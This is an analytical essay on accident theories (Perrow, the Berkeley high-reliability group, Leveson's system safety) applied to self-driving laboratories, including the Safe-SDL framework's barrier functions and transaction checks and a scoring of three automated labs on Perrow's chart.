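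People with a commitment to resilience expect some errors to get through and prepare to contain them. Carrier units normally work below capacity so that one can take over from another, and most officers can do several jobs. Crews keep old methods in use alongside new ones, which preserves their skills and lets them keep working without electricity. Laboratory staff could practise removing a hot sample by hand, or hold drills in which someone jams a rack during a harmless run. They could also keep a cooled slot empty for a stranded sample. Present laboratories are weakest here because they mostly just shut down when something goes wrong. Möller's agent repaired its own program and resumed a campaign after a configuration error, but that campaign was entirely computational, so a bad repair could not have caused a spill.

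Deference to expertise means giving a decision to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The sailor who stops flight operations is the clearest example. In a laboratory, any technician should be able to halt a campaign, even when the professor wants the data and the planner predicts a record result. At night, the system could send furnace alarms to whoever maintains the furnace instead of calling the same student about every fault. Staff also shouldn't assume that the software is the expert. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign from 2026 in which a language model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

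### What automation makes easier

Much of what a crew knows about running an aircraft carrier is unwritten. Rochlin and colleagues write that the ship in operation is the only reliable manual. They describe a computer system for the Carl Vinson that could work as intended only if someone entered almost everything about how the ship operated, which proved nearly impossible.

A self-driving laboratory records much of this as it runs. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), its log can include time-stamped actions, sensor readings, failed runs and the planner's decisions. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) matches each line of code with video and with the history of each well, so scientists can replay a run that went wrong. Sailors pass on their lessons partly as "sea stories", whereas a laboratory can search its whole log for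 earlier signs of a fault. But the log covers only the experiments that the planner chose, and it would not show a shifted backlight unless a sensor or a person recorded its position.

Most experiments can also be delayed, unlike the landing of a plane that is short of fuel. The flow-chemistry campaign lasted 128 hours, but the platform was in use for only 34 of them. It was idle mostly at night and during a stop of almost two days for hardware preparation. Pauses like these give people time to think, which the operators Perrow described lacked. Reactions that generate their own heat are an exception, because they continue even when the software pauses.

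Laboratory staff can also rehearse more easily than the Navy crews who first worked with jets, who could practise only at sea. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, would first run each operation in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, and check the outcome against limits such as maximum temperature and pressure. The machines would act only if the operation passed, and a failure at any stage would abort it and leave a record for investigators. Staff could use the same model to rehearse faults that would be too dangerous to stage. Perrow would reply that a model contains only the connections its builders thought of. This is a serious limitation, though a model with realistic physics might reveal some interactions that nobody deliberately included.

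Software doesn't get tired, so it checks the thousandth vial the same way it checked the first. Rochlin and colleagues regard stability, routine and lack of challenge as serious threats to reliability because they lead people to relax. Automation relieves people of routine pipetting but creates a new routine, watching a machine for weeks while nothing happens. *Safe-SDL* says that ordinary laboratory safety depends on people being there to recognize problems, such as a reaction starting to run away. If nobody is there, engineers have to build that recognition into the system, and they can build in only what they know how to specify.

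### The exchange of 1994

Sagan's book presented the two theories as rivals, with Perrow as the pessimist and the Berkeley group as the optimists. In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a special issue on the dispute. Bourrier (2011) writes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that La Porte denied that the theories competed and described his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow did not accept that the research grew out of his theory, and he suspected that the researchers had become too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. La Porte and Rochlin replied to him jointly.

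Perrow and Sagan worked largely from documents written after something went wrong, while the Berkeley group mainly interviewed people and observed ordinary working days. The two sides also used Perrow's terms differently. The 1987 article on carriers counts Bhopal and Chernobyl among the accidents that meet his criteria, although he excludes both.

La Porte had a good case that both theories could be true. One serious error in a million settings is remarkably few, but a carrier makes thirty to forty thousand settings in a typical deployment, so at that rate it would have a serious error about once every 25 to 33 deployments. Perrow's theory explains why such errors might never stop, even when they are rare for the reasons high-reliability theory gives.

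Perrow had a practical reason to resist this reconciliation, because he wanted society to redesign or abandon some technologies. If people believe that good organization makes those technologies safe enough, they have a reason to keep them. The equivalent choice in a self-driving laboratory is whether to let the system run a dangerous reaction under the supervision of excellent staff or to exclude that reaction.

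### Studying only the successes

The Berkeley group chose organizations that already seemed to have excellent records. Bourrier explains that this was deliberate, and that the group never intended to test a large sample to see which organizations qualified. But researchers cannot tell from success alone what produced it. Suppose that 100 organizations each have a 5% chance of a serious accident over ten years, whatever practices they follow. About 95 will have clean records, and researchers who visit three of those may credit the records to practices that made no difference.

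*Organizing for Reliability* describes a practice that outlived its purpose. An officer inspecting a gun drill asked what one man's role was for, and nobody knew. A veteran of the First World War later explained that the man was holding the horses. High-reliability organizations probably have such leftovers too, and researchers who study only successes cannot easily separate them from the practices that keep people safe.

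The book also warns that the units the researchers studied did not necessarily represent the larger organizations around them. The Enterprise, despite its good record of landing planes, ran aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because it was in an unusually difficult exercise. Similarly, careful work around a laboratory's robots is weak evidence that its staff store solvents safely.

The choice of cases is less of a problem for the claim that high reliability is possible, since one genuine example is enough to establish that. Luck is also a poor explanation for the crews' record with the arresting gear. If they had made a serious error once in every 10,000 settings, the Enterprise would have had about a hundred such errors. Luck could still plausibly explain why much rarer catastrophes did not happen.

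Better evidence about causes comes from changes within one organization. When the Navy cut two weeks from a carrier's training before deployment to save money, Rochlin and colleagues found that the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher. They relied on observation rather than a count of accidents, but their finding connects safety with a particular practice. Self-driving laboratories could make such comparisons more rigorously by planting harmless faults, such as a mislabelled vial of water, and counting how many the staff catch with and without a given practice. Hospitals and research laboratories that deliberately adopt high-reliability practices also provide a fairer test than organizations that researchers picked for their success.

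Dekker and colleagues report that La Porte, one of the founders of high-reliability theory, thought the characteristics his group had found might be necessary but not sufficient for high reliability, and that other organizations could not yet simply copy them. Rochlin, another founder, regretted the label "high-reliability organization" because it implied that the group had measured these organizations against an absolute standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better, and that term also better describes a laboratory that has been running for only a few years.

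## The case for designing the hazards out

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers studied machinery that other people had already designed. Engineers in the system-safety tradition try to remove hazards from a design before anyone builds it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has worked on safety for some forty years, traces this approach in *Safety III* (2020) to American aerospace and defence projects of the 1950s. She helped to write accident reports on the space shuttle Columbia and the Texas City refinery explosion.

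Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that proponents of both theories had treated complexity and coupling as fixed features of an industry, although engineers largely choose them. Nobody can change how a nuclear reaction behaves, but engineers can design the plant around it in many ways.

### Remedies other than backups

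Perrow's pessimism depends partly on the idea that safeguards add complexity and so create new ways to fail. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about backups but say he overlooks cheaper and more effective remedies. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or separate a system's parts so that problems cannot spread. They can also fit an interlock, a device that physically prevents an action while a condition is unsafe. In a self-driving laboratory, they might choose a nonflammable solvent and shape the hydrogen connector so that it cannot fit the nitrogen port, neither of which adds a part that could fail. They might also fit a lock that keeps the furnace door shut while the furnace is hot, though the lock itself could fail.

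Dulac and colleagues make the same case more bluntly, adding that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. This is a good answer to the argument from numbers. The German solar-cell line has more than half a million possible sets of three failures, but the harmful ones probably lead to a few kinds of event, such as a fire, a burst vessel, a toxic leak or a robot striking someone. An engineer can guard against those events directly, as the independent cut-off would have done in the invented accident.

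Perrow could reply that this works only for harms somebody has recognized. A laboratory that makes new compounds might release a gas that its detectors cannot sense. Leveson would not deny this, since she writes that she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything.

The accusation that Perrow considers only redundancy is unfair, at least to his later work. *Accidents, Normal* recommends scaling risky systems back, decoupling them or redesigning them completely. It gives the example of nuclear plants, which have no engineering need to keep spent fuel pools on top of their reactors. The two sides therefore agree on much of what would help, but Perrow doubts that owners will pay for it. He points to Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

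Leveson and colleagues accept that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, but they deny that safety always slows a project down. In their model of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, speeding up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo more work, and it made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget. These findings come from a simulation of one organization and may not apply to self-driving laboratories. A laboratory that halves the number of samples on its heating block, for example, will probably just get fewer results.

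Their other criticism is that Perrow's chart makes wrong predictions. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crashed, while mining, low on the chart, has always been dangerous. Much of this criticism is misplaced. The chart concerns system accidents, and Perrow attributes most mining accidents to preventable component failures, so counting all accidents does not test it. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, but he placed chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

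Their argument is stronger when they quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have judged complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. That would make his argument circular. They recommend rating particular designs instead of whole industries. This suits self-driving laboratories well, because the term covers systems as different as a sealed flow reactor and a room full of mobile robots.

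### Why air traffic control is safe

The Berkeley group offered air traffic control as an example of hazardous work that good organization keeps safe. Leveson and colleagues credit most of that safety to the system's design. Planners divided the sky into sectors that interact little, and only through controlled events such as the handover of an aircraft. They also reserved different airspace for different kinds of flying. Aircraft stay far enough apart, with help from onboard warning devices, for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow agrees that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling. Aircraft carriers also have slack, at least in peacetime, because crews can delay or divert planes. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good records of these systems support Perrow, since his theory never predicted system accidents in loosely coupled systems.

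A high-reliability researcher could answer that controllers have to maintain the distance between aircraft minute by minute, and that colleagues gather behind them to help when traffic is heavy. Managers could also reduce that distance by accepting more flights. This explains how the slack survives, but it doesn't show that the same people could cope without it.

A laboratory could copy the sectors as well as the teamwork. If the heating station could lower its own vials into a cooled tray without the shared robotic arm, a jam elsewhere would delay the samples but not overheat them. The tray would take up bench space, and the interrupted reactions might be useless as data. Perrow expects owners to refuse to accept drawbacks like these.

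Leveson and colleagues also explain why the Navy can let the lowest-ranking sailor stop a landing. The sailor only has authority to abort, which is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots still need to be able to break off a landing, but making that safe requires redesigning the procedures or the runways.

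An emergency stop can itself create a hazard in a self-driving laboratory. A button that cuts all power stops the robotic arm, but it may also stop the pump that cools an exothermic reaction. Before managers give every technician the right to halt a campaign, engineers have to design a safe state for the laboratory to stop in.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce chemicals reliably while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing. Leveson and colleagues note that reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. A laboratory robot that delivers every vial on time is reliable even if two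 of the vials should never be mixed.

Dulac and colleagues accuse high-reliability researchers of confusing reliability with safety. When an operator prevents an accident by breaking a rule, high-reliability researchers call the behaviour reliable, but Dulac and colleagues call it "unreliable but safe". The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable but unsafe, because they followed their training and made the accident worse.

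The Berkeley researchers can fairly reply that they were describing organizations. They called an organization reliable if it kept avoiding catastrophe, and a sailor who halts flights to avoid one contributes to that record. The criticism therefore applies more to the label, which Rochlin also came to regret, than to the practices. Dulac and colleagues think other organizations should copy many aspects of the carriers' safety culture. But the distinction shows a limit to careful work. A dozen listeners who can notice that someone has set the arresting gear wrongly for a plane's weight will not notice an error in the table they all use to find the right setting.

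Leveson and colleagues also object that the Berkeley group generalized from special cases. On a carrier in peacetime, landing planes safely is almost the whole job, whereas most organizations exist to make or discover something, and safety limits how they may do it. Bourrier (2011) answers that the group intended the "high-reliability" label for very few organizations, and that the popular definition corrupts it by covering any organization whose work poses some risk to people or the environment. Her answer defends the original research but makes it less useful as a guide for laboratories.

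### Accidents in which nothing broke

In December 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software shut off the engines too early. When the legs unfolded during the descent, a sensor produced brief false signals. Engineers knew such signals were normal, but the programmers had been told only that a signal from this sensor meant the craft had landed. The legs, sensor, software and engines all met their specifications, but nobody had accounted for how the legs and the software would affect each other.

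Leveson explains such accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. To choose a command, the controller needs a process model, meaning some representation of the state the process is in and how it will respond. Accidents often happen when the process model no longer matches the process. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four kinds of unsafe control:

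- a necessary command is missing
- someone or something gives an unsafe command
- a command comes too early or too late
- an action stops too soon or goes on too long

The invented accident with the underfilled vial fits this scheme. The planner's process model contained 10 ml of solvent when the vial held 9 ml, the command to remove the vial came too late, and the heating went on too long. A laboratory can also go wrong when every part works properly. *Safe-SDL*, the safety framework from February 2026, describes a synthesis that yielded a by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The mass spectrometer identifies molecules by their mass, so it could not distinguish the two, and the system continued and produced a complex mixture. Only the experiment failed, but the same inability to detect a wrong product could have sent a reactive substance into the next step. Staff responded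 by adding a second kind of measurement.

The scheme also covers organizations. Dulac and colleagues describe how Ontario closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water. The private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials lost the feedback they needed. When bacteria later got into the water at Walkerton, about 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. A self-driving laboratory could lose feedback in a similar way if a sensor that measures only pressure replaced the technician who checked the gas lines each week.

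Perrow can treat the Mars lander crash as a design error, because his list of things that can fail includes the design. This answers the objection that his theory ignores accidents without failures, but it stretches "failure" to cover anything that someone should have done differently. It is also unclear which of his two kinds of accident the crash would be, since a single design error is not several failures interacting.

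System safety also has a problem with hindsight, because after any accident an analyst can name a limit that nobody enforced. As with Perrow's theory, engineers can address this by writing a list beforehand, in this case a list of limits. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is an encouraging example. It concentrates on keeping water out of submarines and on recovering if water gets in, and by 2009 it had gone 45 years without losing a submarine through a failure of the hull. But Leveson and colleagues chose this single case because it was a success, which is what they criticize the Berkeley group for doing.

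### Limits that a computer can enforce

*Safe-SDL* applies much the same approach to self-driving laboratories, although it does not cite Leveson. It points out that an AI planner can write a command that is correct code but chemically dangerous. It therefore puts other software between the planner and the machines, so that safety doesn't depend on the planner being right.

Engineers first define the conditions under which the laboratory may operate, an idea that *Safe-SDL* borrows from self-driving cars. They describe the laboratory's state, x, as a list of numbers such as temperatures, pressures, positions and quantities. They write each limit as a function c(x) that must not exceed zero. For a maximum temperature, c(x) is the current temperature minus the maximum. Other suggested limits keep a vessel below 80% of its rated burst pressure, forbid contact between incompatible materials,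 and require less than 50 parts per million of oxygen where a process needs an inert atmosphere.

Checking whether the laboratory is within its limits at this moment isn't enough, since a mixture at 79 °C that is heating rapidly will soon pass a limit of 80 °C. For this *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function, h(x), which measures the remaining margin. The margin is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Every command, u, must satisfy the barrier condition:

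L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

The first two terms add up to the margin's rate of change. The first is the contribution of the process itself, such as a reaction giving off heat, and the second is the contribution of the command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant that engineers pick.

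For temperature, the margin is the maximum minus the present temperature, and the condition becomes:

dT/dt ≤ γ(Tmax − T)

Suppose the limit is 80 °C, the mixture is at 75 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 5 °C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 °C per minute. At 79 °C it may rise by only 0.1 °C per minute, and at 80 °C it may not rise at all. If the planner always commands as much heat as possible, the mixture will be at about 78.2 °C after ten minutes and will keep approaching 80 °C without passing it. A larger γ would allow faster heating but require the equipment to slow the rise more sharply near the limit.

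If the planner's command does not satisfy the condition, the controller replaces it with the closest command that does. In the example, the controller would allow a requested rise of 0.3 °C per minute but reduce a request for 2 °C per minute to 0.5 °C per minute. This suits research better than a simple cut-off because the experiment can continue.

### From request to execution

The barrier works continuously, but a planner issues commands one at a time, and the laboratory may change between a command and its completion. *Safe-SDL* therefore handles each operation as a transaction, as a bank's database does when it makes sure that a transfer either happens completely or does not happen. It calls the sequence CRUTD, after its first five steps:

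1. Create: the planner requests a change, and the software logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. Read: the software reserves the equipment and records what all the relevant sensors show.
3. Undergo: a simulation runs the whole change, because a mixture may start and finish within its limits but exceed them on the way.
4. Test: the software checks the simulated results against the limits, allowing for uncertainty in the simulation.
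5. Do: the machines carry out the command, and the software aborts if the measurements depart too far from the prediction.

The software then confirms that the result matches the request before releasing the equipment. After an abort, the system stays stopped until someone has acknowledged the problem and looked for its cause, so the planner cannot retry on its own.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the sequence with a planner that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. This plan passes the test, and the temperature stays within its limits.

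The comparison with a bank fails once the machines start to act, because a database can reverse a half-finished transfer but nobody can unmix two chemicals. Reserving equipment may also leave a hot vial waiting for an arm that another operation has reserved. Perrow would add that the simulation, the locks and the logs are new parts that can interact. Most of *Safe-SDL* consists of software that controls hazards, whereas Leveson and colleagues would rather remove them.

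The evidence for the framework is thin. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst case a documented intervention on an existing platform, UniLabOS, but does not name the reaction or say how often such interventions work. The paper reports no experiment of its own and relies on other groups' tests of what AI models know about laboratory hazards, and on descriptions of existing systems that use some of the same ideas. Those tests may show that planners need supervision, but not that this form of supervision prevents accidents. The paper also proposes useful measures, such as incidents per hour of operation and the share of safe operations that the software wrongly blocks, but gives no values for them and leaves results from real deployments to later versions.

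### Where the guarantee stops

The mathematics guarantees that a system which starts within its limits will stay within them if the process model is correct, the sensors show the true state, and the equipment is strong enough to carry out the correction. Suppose the mixture at 75 °C is warming itself by 1.2 °C per minute. The controller must cool it by at least 0.7 °C per minute to keep the rise to 0.5 °C per minute. If the cooler can manage only 0.4 °C per minute, no available command satisfies the condition.

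An incorrect model is worse because the controller can keep issuing commands that satisfy the condition only according to the model. Suppose the reaction itself heats the mixture by 1.2 °C per minute, but the model predicts 0.3 °C. The controller permits the heater to add another 0.2 °C per minute, and the mixture warms by 1.4 °C per minute instead of 0.5 °C. As the temperature climbs, the controller reduces the heating and then begins to cool, but always by 0.9 °C per minute too little. If the planner keeps requesting the maximum heat allowed, the mixture passes 80 °C after about four and a half minutes. A real reaction would probably pass it sooner, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter. The rule that aborts an operation when measurements depart from the prediction might catch the error in time, but only if the cooler can still stop the reaction.

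Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The proof can show that a program enforces a specified limit, but not that the limit or the chemistry behind it is right.

Chemists can measure how much heat a familiar reaction releases and how fast, but self-driving laboratories are often built to run reactions that nobody has measured. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about the heat from new reactions and narrow operating limits until experiments provide better data. It acknowledges that fixed limits confine a laboratory to conditions people already understand, which restricts the exploration it was built for. It proposes limits that widen safely as the system learns, but these still need research.

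The underfilled vial shows how an incorrect model could make the whole sequence fail. The simulation would have assumed 10 ml of solvent, as the planner did, and the faulty balance's reading would have matched. A temperature barrier might not have intervened, because the heating block stayed at its set temperature. A pressure limit would have helped only if the vial had a pressure sensor.

Some protections require much less knowledge. *Safe-SDL* discusses several for high-temperature work, including relief valves that open without any command and limits on the total energy an experiment can release. Suppose that a vial's contents absorb 20 joules for each degree they warm, and that the ingredients could release at most 200 joules however they reacted. The reaction can warm the vial by no more than 10 °C, whether it takes a second or an hour. If the heater cannot exceed 65 °C, the vial will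 stay below 80 °C even if the cooling fails and the planner's model is wrong. A chemist still has to estimate the 200 joules, but that is easier than predicting how fast an unknown reaction will go. If no one can estimate the maximum energy, the laboratory can use a smaller vial or skip that experiment.

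## Where closed-loop laboratories fall on Perrow's chart

Perrow's chart plots interactions from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. At the top right, where system accidents are most likely, Perrow put nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants and recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from unrelated organisms. He put universities and research firms, which are complex but loosely coupled, at the bottom right. Self-driving laboratories often do research using the kinds of processes found in chemical plants, so they could belong in either corner.

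### Why chemical plants and universities are in different corners

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow treats chemical plants as tightly coupled because their reactions are almost instantaneous and nobody can delay or prolong them. He also treats them as complex, partly because operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. He quotes an engineer whose plant had a serious failure. The start-up procedure assumed that reducing the fuel pressure would directly lower the temperature of the gas leaving a furnace, but staff later learned that this was true over only part of the range. At other settings, surplus fuel passed unburned into the next section without changing the reading, so an operator watching only that temperature could easily misjudge how far to reduce the pressure.

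For recombinant DNA, Perrow instead feared what he called eco-system accidents, in which something people have made forms unexpected links with the natural world. Such links are hard to trace, and because the material is new, nobody knows much about how it will behave outside the lab. His entry for DNA therefore seems to describe an escaped organism more than work at the bench. Gene splicing at a university could go in two places on the chart, depending on whether the analyst treats the department or the organism as the system.

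Universities are loosely coupled because students can take courses in different orders and learn the same material by different routes. They are also complex in Perrow's sense, even though they have little sophisticated machinery, while he calls the production of F-16 fighter planes linear, though far from simple. Robots and AI therefore don't by themselves make a laboratory complex in his sense, and complexity is a matter of degree.

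### Scoring three laboratories

*Accidents, Normal* lists eight marks of complexity and six of tight coupling. Most are easy to recognize in a laboratory, but two need explanation. The first is a common-mode connection, a part that serves several others, so that one failure affects them all. The second is whether backups and substitutes exist only where designers put them, or whether people can improvise them. At Three Mile Island, staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One failed fairly quickly, but the other ran for days.

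The marks can be applied to three documented systems. Lee and colleagues describe AlphaFlow as a compact flow reactor that combines ingredient injection, reaction, measurement, separation and cleaning in one platform with very narrow channels. The A-Lab has separate stations and shared robots. In the third system, OpenAI's agent directed experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. In the table, D means that a score is based on a published description of the system or its type, and J means that it is a judgement.

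| Perrow's mark | AlphaFlow | A-Lab | OpenAI and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | | | |
| Parts close together | Yes (D): one compact platform | No (D): separate stations | Partly (J): robots together, agent elsewhere |
| Common-mode connections | Yes (J): shared pumps and tubing | Yes (D): shared robot arm | Yes (J): one agent directs every round |
| Interconnected subsystems | Yes (D): modules join directly | Partly (D): robots and software link the stations | Yes (J): agent, network and robots |
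| Limited substitutions | No (D): modules are easy to swap | Partly (J): some instruments may have no spare | Partly (J): some instruments may have no spare |
| Feedback loops | Yes (D): results guide the next run | Yes (D): results guide the next recipe | Yes (D): results guide the next round |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Partly (J): flow rate also changes reaction time | Yes (J): planner, scheduler and devices | Yes (J): agent, scheduler and devices |
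| Indirect information | Partly (J): closed channels, but built-in measurement | Yes (D): software infers the product from X-rays | Yes (J): the agent has only transmitted data |
| Limited understanding | Yes (J): unfamiliar conditions | Yes (J): new compounds | Yes (J): untried mixtures |
| **Tight coupling** | | | |
| Work cannot wait | Partly (J): liquid keeps reacting | No (D): work halts until a student responds | Partly (J): biological ingredients deteriorate |
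| Fixed order of steps | Yes (J): liquid moves through set stages | Partly (J): staff can reorder samples but not steps | Partly (J): staff can reorder samples but not steps |
| Only one way to reach the goal | No (J): the planner can try other conditions | No (D): up to five initial recipes per compound | No (D): more than 36,000 different reactions |
| Little slack | Yes (J): one reactor | Partly (J): few people available at night | Partly (J): other work may need the robots |
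| Backups only by design | Yes (J): little access during a run | Partly (D): a student can attempt repairs remotely | Partly (J): staff on site can improvise |
| Substitutes only by design | Partly (D): easy to swap, but only for compatible modules | Partly (J): staff can do some steps by hand | Partly (J): staff can do some steps by hand |

If "yes" counts as one and "partly" as a half, AlphaFlow scores 6 out of 8 for complexity and 4 out of 6 for coupling. The A-Lab scores 6 and 2, and the OpenAI and Ginkgo system scores 7 and 2.5. On these figures, all three are complex, but only AlphaFlow, the smallest, is more tightly than loosely coupled. The A-Lab, which has a furnace and robots, is closer to Perrow's research firms than to his chemical plants.

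These totals are rough because Perrow gave the marks no weights and set no threshold, and because 27 of the 42 scores are judgements. If every judgement about AlphaFlow's coupling were one step too high, its coupling score would fall to 2. If every judgement about the A-Lab's coupling were one step too low, its score would rise to 3.5. With both changes, their order would reverse. The complexity scores are more reliable, since AlphaFlow and the A-Lab would still get at least half the marks after a similar reduction.

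Perrow also lists limited substitution under both complexity and coupling, so a lack of spare parts raises a laboratory's score on both axes. This gives some support to the claim in *Beyond Normal Accidents* that complexity and coupling are not really separate.

### Seconds, hours and days

A single score for coupling hides large differences within a laboratory. A more useful measure is the time left before harm occurs, minus the time people or machines need to notice the problem, understand it and act. If the result is negative, the process is too tightly coupled for people or machines to prevent the harm.

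A runaway reaction can leave only seconds. Suppose that a mixture is heating itself by r °C per minute, and that this rate doubles with every 10 °C of warming. If T₀ is the starting temperature, the temperature T changes at the rate:

dT/dt = r × 2^((T − T₀)/10)

If the vessel loses no heat and the ingredients do not run out, the temperature approaches infinity after 10/(r ln 2) minutes, where r is the initial rate of warming in °C per minute. For a rate of 1 °C per minute, that is 14.4 minutes. Real ingredients do run out, so the temperature would peak instead, but the formula shows how quickly the time to intervene shrinks. When the mixture has warmed by 10 °C, 7.2 minutes remain, and when it has warmed by 50 °C, only 27 seconds. A student who needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and find the right camera would be too late in either case, but an automatic cooling system might act in time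 in both.

A jam in the sample queue usually leaves minutes or hours to fix it. The same jam may be harmless or dangerous, depending on which samples are waiting. A cooled powder can probably stay in its crucible until morning, but a vial that should come off the heat after ten minutes cannot wait.

A campaign based on a mistake may run for days before it does any harm beyond wasted materials and bad data. Someone who checks the results every morning could catch the mistake within a day. But a faster lab can waste more experiments in that day. OpenAI's agent tested thousands of reactions per round, and a mistaken choice could have affected every reaction in a round before anyone saw a result.

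These processes can also affect one another. A faulty measurement may lead a planner to move towards hotter conditions for three days. During that time the campaign is loosely coupled, since anyone could stop it and look at the data. It becomes tightly coupled when the ingredients for the hottest experiment start to react.

### Which processes can pause

The ability to pause loosens coupling because people can examine a fault in one stage before it reaches the next. Dry powders, stable solutions and finished measurements can generally wait, so a laboratory that handles only these could stop all its machines for a weekend and lose little except time.

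Chemical and biological processes, however, can continue after the machines stop. Heat-generating reactions still need cooling and stirring, and some materials need a continuous supply of inert gas to keep oxygen away. A polymer may set inside a tube if the pump stops, and living cells keep using up their nutrients. A safe pause therefore means continuing to cool, stir or feed the material, or bringing the process to a proper end.

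Engineers could therefore label each step with how long it can wait and what must keep running meanwhile. Before going home, staff could then check whether the night's schedule contained a step that nobody could interrupt safely. The labels would depend on what chemists knew about the materials, so a new mixture would need a short limit until someone had tested it.

### What the scheduler does to slack

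Orchestration software can easily remove slack, because idle machines look like waste. Lee and colleagues list experiments per unit of time as one of three measures on which self-driving laboratories must improve. They recommend that the software optimize the robot arms' movements, coordinate parallel tasks and minimize idle time between experiments. Each of these increases output, but an arm with less idle time is less likely to be free to remove a hot vial immediately.

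A simple model of a queue shows the cost. Suppose that one robot arm takes two minutes on average to move a sample, and that both the requests and the length of each move vary at random. If the arm is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, a sample waits on average:

2 × ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes

When the arm is busy half the time, the average wait is two minutes. At 90% it is 18 minutes, and at 95% it is 38 minutes. Going from 90% to 95% moves only about 6% more samples but more than doubles the wait. A good scheduler shortens these waits considerably by planning moves in advance. After a jam, though, the plan no longer matches what is happening, and a laboratory that normally runs at 95% has very little spare capacity to catch up.

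A laboratory can use the same software to create slack. The software can reorder samples, send one to a spare furnace or delay a hazardous reaction until someone is in the building. Perrow treats sequences that people can reorder as a sign of loose coupling. A laboratory manager could also cap the robot arm's use at, say, 70% while samples are being heated, and accept fewer results.

Perrow uses the tanker Torrey Canyon, which ran aground in 1967, to show how production pressure can use up slack. The captain had to catch a high tide in Wales or wait five days for another, so he took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands that would save about six hours, and stayed at full speed. Fishing boats delayed his final turn, he had left the steering on automatic, and by the time the ship began to respond it was too late. About 100,000 tons of oil escaped. Perrow says the production pressure moved the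 ship towards the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart. Researchers who fill every gap in a schedule before a conference deadline move their laboratory in the same direction, even though the equipment is unchanged.

### Modules and hidden connections

Lee and colleagues recommend modular designs, in which each instrument or component is an independent unit that engineers can replace with little disruption. It seems natural to expect that such a laboratory would be simpler in Perrow's sense too. A method from software engineering gives a way to check. Engineers draw each part as a point, draw an arrow wherever one part depends on another, and calculate:

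V = e − n + 2

Here e is the number of arrows, n is the number of points, and V is roughly the number of independent paths through the system. A chain of four points has three arrows, so V is 1.

Suppose a laboratory has ten stations and each exchanges messages directly with every other. There are then 90 arrows and ten points, so V is 82. If the stations communicate only through a central scheduler, there are 20 arrows and 11 points, so V is 11. By this measure, modules that share one scheduler are simpler than modules that all communicate directly, but the scheduler becomes a common-mode connection for all ten stations.

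In 1980, American military screens showed a Soviet missile attack that was not happening. Perrow traces the alarm to a device that routed messages to several command posts. It continually sent a test message in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two. The command posts were separate but all depended on this device, and operators at headquarters had no screen that showed what it was sending. Staff recognized the alarm as false within minutes because satellites and radar showed no missiles.

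John Sammarco, an engineer at a US government laboratory for mining safety, tested whether complexity inside a computer system affects the people who operate it. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, had 32 people operate both a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system. Half used the simpler version first and half the more complex one, and all filled in a questionnaire after each set of tasks. They found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of the 15 measures calculated from the system's diagram correlated with their answers.

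The experiment suggests that people notice the effects of internal connections even when they cannot see the connections. But a lighting system is very different from a chemistry laboratory, and the questionnaire recorded people's opinions, which may differ from their ability to diagnose a real fault. A diagram also shows only the connections that somebody thought to draw. It would include the message from the scheduler to the furnace but probably omit solvent vapour drifting between modules. Perrow's theory is mainly about unanticipated connections like the vapour, so a modular laboratory may be just as complex as a non-modular one even if its diagram is simpler.

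### Does the chart predict accidents?

The chart would be more useful if systems in its top right corner had more accidents than others. Perrow cited a study of chemical plants by Frederick Wolf and a colleague as support for his theory. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, Wolf (2001) noted that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984 and presented a statistical one.

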